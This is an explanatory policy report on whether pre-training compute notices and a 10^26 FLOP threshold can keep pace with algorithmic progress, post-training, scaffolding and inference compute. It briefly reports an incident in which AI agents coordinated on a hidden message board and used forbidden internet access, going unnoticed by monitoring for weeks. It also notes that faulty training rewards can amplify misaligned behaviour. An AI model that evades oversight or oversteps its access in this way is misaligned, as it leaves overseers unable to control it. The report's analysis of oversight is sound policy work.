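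SB 1047 would have given officials slightly less time than the EU's rule, but would also have required the developer to have its security measures and shutdown procedure ready by 10 May, whether or not officials had read the protocol. A faster cluster would not have weakened this requirement, because the safeguards had to be in place before the first day of training, however long the run lasted.

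### How long officials take to respond

Officials need much longer to understand a planned run than the few minutes it takes to read a short notice. The proposed American rule gave companies up to 51 days to answer, correct and clarify in one full round of questions, not counting the time BIS needed to write its questions and read the answers. Even if the developer in the example had reported its plan on 15 April and BIS had sent its questions the same day, the round could have lasted until 5 June, almost four weeks into the run. With a filing on 15 July, it could have lasted until 4 September.

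Next, the authority may want to test the model. In their illustration, Erben and colleagues allow four weeks to set up equipment and assign experts. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how long similar work took in practice. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

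This was quick, and the investigators had advantages that an official with a notice would lack. The model already existed, OpenAI had given them access, and they knew which events to look at. An authority that has to negotiate access to an unfamiliar model would probably need more time.

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. The company's monitoring raised the alarm only on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs. If a company with full access to its own model and records can take this long to understand what it has seen, an authority will not learn much quickly from a compute estimate.

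The time needed for court action is harder to estimate. Judges in many countries can issue emergency orders within days, but they need a legal basis and some evidence of danger. A notice that a company plans to use 2.1 × 10^26 operations provides neither. Before training there is no model to examine, so the evidence would have to concern the developer, for example its failure to protect earlier models.

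Governments can sometimes act fast once a model is on the market. In June 2026 the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. But customers were already using those models, so the case is a poor guide to how officials would respond to a plan to train one.

Making a rule takes far longer than any training run in the examples above. The Commerce Department sent out its first mandatory survey 88 days after the 2023 executive order, and it could act that fast because it used an existing legal power. It published the proposed rule on quarterly filings 317 days after the order, and had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order, almost 15 months after Biden had signed the order. In California, nearly 20 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the signing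 of SB 53.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. He notes that AI models struggled to write a single coherent line of code four years ago and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

In the example, the EU's rule gives the AI Office 80 days, which is enough time to ask questions and arrange tests if it starts promptly, but far too little to create a new legal power. So a government has to establish any power it wants to use in response to a notice, such as the power to demand better security or stop the run, before the notice arrives.

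### What has to happen before the run

Some precautions lose much of their value if they come late. Once pretraining begins, somebody can steal the model's weights, and improving security later will not recover a stolen copy. A developer that wants to keep dangerous material out of the training data has to remove it before the model learns from it. After the break-in, OpenAI began building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and tightening control over model weights. An authority could ask about all of these measures before a training run.

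*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for AI legislation, gives a practical example from November 2026. Anthropic voluntarily delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running finished models to projects that included alignment.

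Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the pause's effect on AI progress and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

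The figure is so low mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the pause. Its staff can keep improving their methods and use the improvements when pretraining starts, so the model that begins training in January should be better than the one that would have begun in November.

Waiting after training has a larger effect in the same group's modelling. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day waiting period throughout the coming acceleration of AI research, this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, at 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait.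 They explain that even these delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pause before pretraining, because Anthropic delayed one run once, whereas the other estimates assume a wait after every new model, so the delays add up. All the figures are medians or single results from modeling a process that nobody has observed, and the AI Futures Project considers its own figures highly uncertain.

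Still, the estimate is useful for deciding what a government should do with early notice. Holding up a single run while research continues does very little to slow AI progress. But six weeks can be valuable for getting better security and testing in place by the time the model arrives, and a delay of 2 to 3 days in dangerous capabilities doesn't measure that benefit. Anthropic gave better security and testing as its reason.

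Amodei also wants companies to complete a risk assessment each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and wants the government to be able to block either step if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland supports both ideas but warns that disputes over such decisions seem unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. This power would let officials insist on preparation in the weeks before a run, but they would have to work faster than BIS had planned to. Anthropic's six weeks are nine days shorter than the time a company could have taken to complete one round of BIS's questions.

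## How fast do better algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold?

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts any such reduction as progress, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. As efficiency rises, a fixed compute threshold misses more of the models legislators meant it to cover. A central estimate from late 2025 implies that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP now will need less than 10^25 in about 15 months.

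### How the required compute falls

Suppose that the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g every year. After t years:

compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

The time it takes to fall by some factor F is therefore:

t = log F ÷ log g

If g is 6, a tenfold fall in the compute needed takes a little over 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years). If the compute needed halves every eight months, g is about 2.8 and the same fall takes about 27 months. The table starts with a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP.

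| Time passed | Halving every eight months | Falling sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

President Biden's executive order set the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, just over three years ago. If efficiency has risen sixfold a year since then, a run just under the threshold today produces a model that would have needed more than 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2023. At the slower rate, it would have needed about 2 × 10^27. A fixed threshold therefore lets more capable models stay below it each year.

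Laws change slowly compared with algorithms. California took about 20 months to get from SB 1047 to SB 53, and in that time the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen about 20-fold at the faster rate and almost sixfold at the slower one.

### How researchers have measured the rate

The slower rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8.4 months. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 months to 14.3, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 6.4 each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives nearly the same range, a factor of 2 to 6. Research on image recognition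 found a halving every nine months, with a wider interval of 4 to 25 months.

One difficulty with such estimates is that developers were using more compute and better algorithms at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate them. They collected 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks. No benchmark covers the whole period, because old ones become too easy and new ones start out too hard. The researchers therefore placed every model and every benchmark on one common scale:

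expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the scores can be used to compare even models that have no test in common.

They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

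Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

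The estimate of k is weak because it rests on only twelve models, all from one company. The first two Llama generations imply yearly falls by factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range is 1 to 50 times a year. Their central rate was faster when they tracked the most efficient models at each date instead of the most capable ones.

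| What the researchers followed | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.4) | 28 months (15 to 48) |
| Most capable models (Ho and colleagues) | 6 times (1 to 50) | 15 months (7 months to never) |
| Most efficient models (Ho and colleagues) | 9 times (3 to 40) | 13 months (7 to 25) |

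Sixfold a year is a reasonable working figure, but there is little data behind k. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Much larger numbers also circulate, based on the price of a fixed capability, which has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year. That fall also reflects cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and extra training to make models cheaper to run, so it is of little use for estimating how fast a training threshold weakens.

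### Has the rate risen?

All three estimates rely on past data, and several signs suggest that progress has since sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so some of it comes from post-training rather than more efficient pretraining.

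METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Improvement in capability scores has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Larger training runs could also make loss fall faster, so the estimate is only indirect evidence about algorithmic efficiency.

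METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI systems speed up the research that raises efficiency. Its main estimate is that Anthropic's research has accelerated over the past year and that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

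Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below 50%. The argument uses a model in which progress depends on research labour and on the compute available for experiments:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.5, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and Tadepalli thinks METR credited AI with some of the effect of those purchases. The dispute matters for rules that would restrict research compute, but less for a compute threshold, because faster progress weakens the threshold whether AI or extra compute causes it, and a company can spend its research compute on thousands of small experiments that are each far below 10^26 FLOP.

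*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made about half of them even under a strict cap, such as eight H100 chips or the compute used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The compute needed for the more demanding innovations has doubled each year. Still, much of the work that weakens a threshold uses too little compute for any threshold to reasonably cover.

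### Gains that depend on scale

A constant g in the formula implies that a better method is equally useful in every run, which is often untrue. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: a mixture-of-experts design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

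Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) support this. They compared a modern Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a "retro" version that lacks the improvements made since 2017, and with an LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced. At small scales, the improvements that help runs of every size produced little total gain, and combining them gave less than the product of their separate gains.

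Most of the progress came from the move to the Transformer and from the Chinchilla correction of 2022, which changed how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the Chinchilla correction took so long partly because the error made little difference until training runs became huge.

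Two large steps dominate the history of algorithmic progress, so that history is a poor basis for estimating a smooth yearly rate. A threshold might work well for two years and then lose most of its usefulness when a single method spreads.

Because the gain depends on scale, it helps developers of large models more than developers of small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a capability that needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP before the new design would need 10^25 after it, while one that needed 1.1 × 10^20 would still need 10^20. The required compute therefore falls faster near the legal thresholds than at smaller scales. This somewhat eases the concern about dangerous models trained on a few dozen chips, but a threshold of 10^26 would still weaken.

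It might also mean that a developer who stopped adding compute would eventually stop improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough compute to exploit them, so progress at a fixed amount of compute has a ceiling. But the paper also offers another explanation of the evidence, which is that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If they had a reason to stay under a limit, they would presumably look for methods that work below it.

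Some evidence points to slower change, at least for certain abilities. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated an upper limit, the score that the best models reach with current post-training. They fitted these limits to earlier generations of models and tested them on later ones. The old limits still held on four of the six benchmarks, with errors below 2%, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising.

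This is hard to reconcile with a uniform sixfold gain. One possible reason is that typical models have been catching up with the best models of their size, which raises average efficiency without raising the best performance possible at that size. Improvement is also hard to detect on a benchmark where many models already score near the maximum. If the difference between mathematics and the other tests is real, a fixed threshold weakens quickly for some dangerous abilities and slowly for others. Nobody has measured the rate separately for the abilities that worry governments most, such as help with biological weapons.

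### What Anthropic disclosed

Until December 2026, the debate about closed models relied mostly on outsiders' estimates of their training compute. On 4 December, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, made the same point on X and added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. In many cases the models used considerably less than 10^26. McCandlish later clarified that the totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic therefore did not get below 10^26 simply by leaving reinforcement learning out of the count.

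Kaplan argues that rapid algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities, so total training compute is a much worse guide to what a model can do than its pretraining loss. As AI makes research more productive, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. Compute overall is still perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

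Anthropic's figures for individual models, as 机器之心 reports them, are consistent with this account. Fable is the company's largest line of models, and Opus is the next largest.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | September | 0.237 | 179.4 |

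Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which came out up to three months earlier. Post-training could explain the higher score but not the lower loss, so Anthropic must have improved its pretraining in some way. This does not prove that Opus 5.5 needed less compute, because a developer can also lower a smaller model's loss by training it for longer.

The company did not name the models below 10^26 FLOP or give a figure for any of them. Outsiders do not know what numerical precision the operations used, or whether the totals include compute spent generating synthetic data. The disclosures also do not cover other developers. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov guessed that the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26, and that Fable, the related Mythos models and probably Opus 5.5 were above it. Nesov has lowered an earlier estimate of 3 × 10^26 for the initial training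 of Opus 4 models. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a government without access to company records would have trouble deciding which models its law covers.

### What this means for laws set at 10^26

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to decide what counts as a frontier model. Most of the year's Claude models apparently fall outside this definition, so SB 53 would not require a report at their release, however capable they were.

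The effect on Anthropic is smaller than this suggests. If Nesov is right about Fable, Anthropic has crossed the threshold at least once, so it remains a frontier developer and must follow its safety framework. A rival that reached the same capabilities through smaller runs would never become a frontier developer and would have no obligations to the state.

Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how the law counts operations. SB 53 adds the compute used for later changes to that of the original run, while 机器之心 describes Anthropic's figures as covering single training runs. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and later uses another 5 × 10^25 to turn it into a successor. Neither amount exceeds the threshold, but the successor's legal total is 1.1 × 10^26, which does. Some Claude models could be in this position, but Anthropic has not published enough to determine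 whether they are.

Developers need larger algorithmic gains to get below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP than to get below the American ones. A run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is well below the American thresholds but still requires notice to the European Commission. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a developer could match that run's result with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 11 months. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for American laws to use 10^25 as well.

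### Wider access and faster progress at the frontier

More efficient algorithms let more developers reach a capability that once took an enormous training run. They also let the largest developers reach new capabilities sooner with the compute they already have. These two effects have very different consequences for notice before training.

Suppose better algorithms only widen access to existing abilities. A leading developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to build the first model with some dangerous ability, and must give notice because the legal threshold is 10^26. Fifteen months later, a smaller company can build an equally able model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP without giving notice. The authority doesn't know about the smaller company's model, but it has had more than a year to study the ability and prepare defences.

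The leader, meanwhile, has kept buying chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the models that use the most grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, the leader's next run, 15 months later, would use about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. As long as leaders use better algorithms to make more capable models rather than to shrink their runs, their largest runs stay above the threshold, and every new capability appears first in a model that required notice.

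*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports this picture, concluding that compute was the main driver of advances at the frontier. Over the period it covers, frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Below the frontier, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. This evidence suggests that better methods did far more to put existing abilities into small, cheap models than to improve the best models.

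Faster frontier progress undermines the argument, because a developer can build something new without crossing the threshold. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year at constant compute. Unless competition forced it to use more compute, a developer that stayed at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore keep making more capable models, at a little over half the usual pace, without ever giving notice under a 10^26 rule.

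The December disclosures show that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold has therefore already failed in part, because new capabilities do not always appear first in runs above it. The leading developers' *largest* runs may still remain above it. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next pretraining run, planned for January, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

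Some of the smaller models may also get their strength from a larger one. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from a Mythos model. If so, a run above the threshold came first, and a notice rule would have covered the larger model even though it missed the smaller one. But the authority would learn from that notice only that a large run was planned, and would have to ask what else the company meant to build from it.

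Kaplan and the Secret Sauce paper disagree about what drives progress at the frontier, perhaps partly because of the data. The paper appeared in February 2026, before any of the models in the table above. It also compares industry-wide improvements with compute and treats each developer's private methods separately, though those methods create up to 61-fold differences in the compute needed for the same capability. Anthropic can see the effect of its own private methods, and outsiders mostly cannot. McCandlish's remark makes it plausible that outsiders have increasingly overestimated the compute behind closed models. If so, they have also credited compute with progress that came from algorithms.

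Whether a developer could stay at the frontier below 10^26 FLOP depends on its rivals. If they kept improving by 0.55 points a year, Ho and colleagues' value of k implies that a developer with constant compute would have to raise its efficiency about 26-fold every year to keep up. That rate is within the range of published estimates but more than four times the central one. Keeping up would be easier if the rivals also stopped enlarging their training runs, or if AI sped up research as much as Kaplan expects.

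As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given capability with fewer chips. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100 chips need about 289 days to perform 10^25 FLOP, but only 29 days for 10^24. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24 in about two years and seven months, so the same chips could reach it in 29 days. *The Closing Window* warns that developers will eventually be able to train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough.

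backslashN fears that the day when unmonitored clusters become dangerous is close, and perhaps already here. One proposed international agreement, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities really take. If Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and this year's new methods are worth a factor of three, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

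## How much capability is added after the notified training run?

A single technique applied after pretraining can improve a model on some tasks as much as a training run five to twenty times larger would, often for less than 1% of the training cost. Those figures date from 2023, and developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning. Notice before training gives an authority the size of a planned run. The model's capabilities a year later also depend on reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, the software around the model, and inference compute, the computation a finished model uses when it answers or works on a task. A developer can foresee only some of these gains when it gives notice.

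### A common unit for later gains

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten extra points on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first systematic attempt to put such improvements on one scale. They asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique, and called the ratio the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

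1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the technique would match that performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one experiment, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of maths word problems, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. This combination beat a 175-billion-parameter version that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so on these problems the method improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold.

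Often no larger model offers such a neat comparison. Davidson and colleagues then assumed that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. In another maths experiment, about 200 times more training compute raised the score by 20 percentage points, while a better way of training the checker raised it by 8:

compute-equivalent gain = 200^(8 ÷ 20) ≈ 8

The table gives some of their estimates.

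| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Running the model as an agent that plans and retries | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
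| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests; over 67 on hard maths | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments themselves, and the inventors of a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best. A very high figure may also mean only that extra training barely helps on a particular test. The method gives a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on a hard maths benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their estimates look implausibly high. The gains were smaller when they repeated the step-by-step estimate with newer models.

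The gains are also narrower than those from a larger training run, which improves performance on most tasks. A 20-fold gain on some tasks therefore doesn't make a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP equivalent to a 10^27 FLOP model overall. Combining several techniques on the same task also probably yields less than the product of their separate gains. But even a fivefold gain on one task makes the model perform that task like one trained with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American thresholds.

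### Reinforcement learning

Most of these estimates predate reasoning models, which developers train through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Better evidence on reasoning models came in late 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so if two models have the same loss but different capabilities, most of the difference probably arose after pretraining.

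Kaplan measured capability on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The index combines many benchmarks, using a method developed by Ho and colleagues that places models and tests on a single scale. Anthropic's version adds internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the method. Scores from the two versions should not be mixed. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, reports that Fable 5.1 scores 164 on the public index, but its score on Anthropic's version is 174.6.

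机器之心 gives the figures from Kaplan's charts to more decimal places than oaoage, and the two agree apart from rounding:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so Anthropic's 0.279 and OpenAI's 0.904 are not comparable, but models from the same company can be compared. Anthropic's Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss, and OpenAI's models gained 22 points with almost no change. By comparison, the gap between Fable 5, from June 2026, and the strongest model Anthropic was using internally in November is 16.4 points.

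Part of the 22-point gain comes from extra inference compute rather than reinforcement learning, because o1 and o3 write out far more reasoning than GPT-4o before they answer. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. This seems fair, since GPT-4o had not been trained to make good use of so much reasoning. Loss measured on a company's code may also miss improvements in a model's knowledge of other subjects.

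Trends across the industry fit the same explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models and dates to April 2024 on its own index. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss was then falling by only about 0.022 a year, so a faster fall in that loss cannot explain the acceleration. Since February 2026 the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, and improvements in pretraining are probably contributing more again.

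Pachocki sees post-training differently. He says developers mostly use other methods to harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Some older evidence supports him. Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helps large models more than small ones, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. If he is right, an authority could still use the size of a planned pretraining run to get some idea of how much later techniques could draw out of the model, but not to predict how much of that potential the developer will reach, or when.

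A developer plans reinforcement learning before release, reserves chips for it and can include the expected operations in its notice. It is much less able to predict the result. Nobody could have worked out from GPT-4o's loss that o3 would score 149. The developer may also return to an old pretrained model with a better method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their equal losses suggest but do not prove that they share a pretrained model. If they do, a notice about that pretraining run would have been at least eight months old when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out.

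Reinforcement learning can add unwanted behaviour as well as skill. According to 机器之心, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and Kaplan warns that intense training can amplify misaligned behaviour if even one of them has a badly designed reward. A developer can describe its planned environments in a notice but will not know which rewards are faulty.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually improves a model mainly in one field. Google researchers fine-tuned PaLM, a large language model, on 118 gigabytes of scientific text after changing the data cleaning to keep mathematical symbols. On the hardest maths tests, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version beat the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM. On easier tests, the gain was only about fivefold.

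A developer that plans to add capability after the notified training run can say so in its notice and name the field it has in mind, but it cannot do this for work by others. Researchers at Microsoft fine-tuned a small model from Meta's LLaMA family on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their model, Orca, roughly matched ChatGPT in a broad range of subjects. Meta had released LLaMA before GPT-4 was public, so it could not have anticipated Orca in a notice.

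Anyone can do this kind of work once a model's weights are public. When a model is available only through its developer's servers, the developer can refuse a fine-tuning job or monitor how customers use the fine-tuned model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such monitoring would reduce the need to predict every enhancement in advance.

### Tools and surrounding software

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Software around it, often called scaffolding, can run the model repeatedly, store its notes, let it test its own code and connect it to the internet. On a coding test, GPT-3.5 with scaffolding outperformed GPT-4 with only a few worked examples to help it, although GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train.

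The compute-equivalent gain has no meaning for tasks that a model cannot do without the software, however large its training run. For example, researchers connected GPT-4 to web search and a liquid-handling laboratory robot. Given a short instruction such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", the system could look up a procedure and write the code for the robot.

These gains are the hardest to foresee, because outsiders often write the software after a model's release. AutoGPT, a program that prompted GPT-4 to set tasks and carry them out, topped the list of trending projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2023, the month after GPT-4 came out. Even a developer may not foresee its own later work. OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020 and added a web browser in 2021. The browser and a system for choosing the best of several answers improved a 760-million-parameter version's score on a test of truthfulness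 more than enlarging it to 175 billion parameters would have.

Davidson and colleagues recommend treating measurements of dangerous capabilities as lower bounds and leaving a safety buffer for later improvements. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and treated the danger level as reached if the model passed half the tasks. Such a buffer requires testing a model, so it can correct for later gains at release but not at the time of notice.

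### Inference compute

The simplest way to get more from a finished model is to let it work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect in its technical paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI ran six leading models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics and medicine. It also drew on two related sets of cybersecurity tests that covered ten models.

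The models had token budgets 10 to 1,000 times the benchmarks' published defaults. When a model's working text grew too long, the software condensed it so that the model could continue. The models could submit unlimited answers, in some cases with minimal feedback on whether an answer was correct.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, a budget of 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%. About 8% of the institute's narrower cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some took 50 million.

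The institute also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete four times out of five, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models on cybersecurity tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. In a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

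On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. The unlimited submissions probably inflate the models' scores on tests where a real user could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. The set-up is realistic enough for hacking, because an attacker can see whether the attack has worked.

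A large budget per task is still tiny next to a training run. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, as in the forward pass during training. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B processed 50 million tokens, it would use:

2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^7) ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

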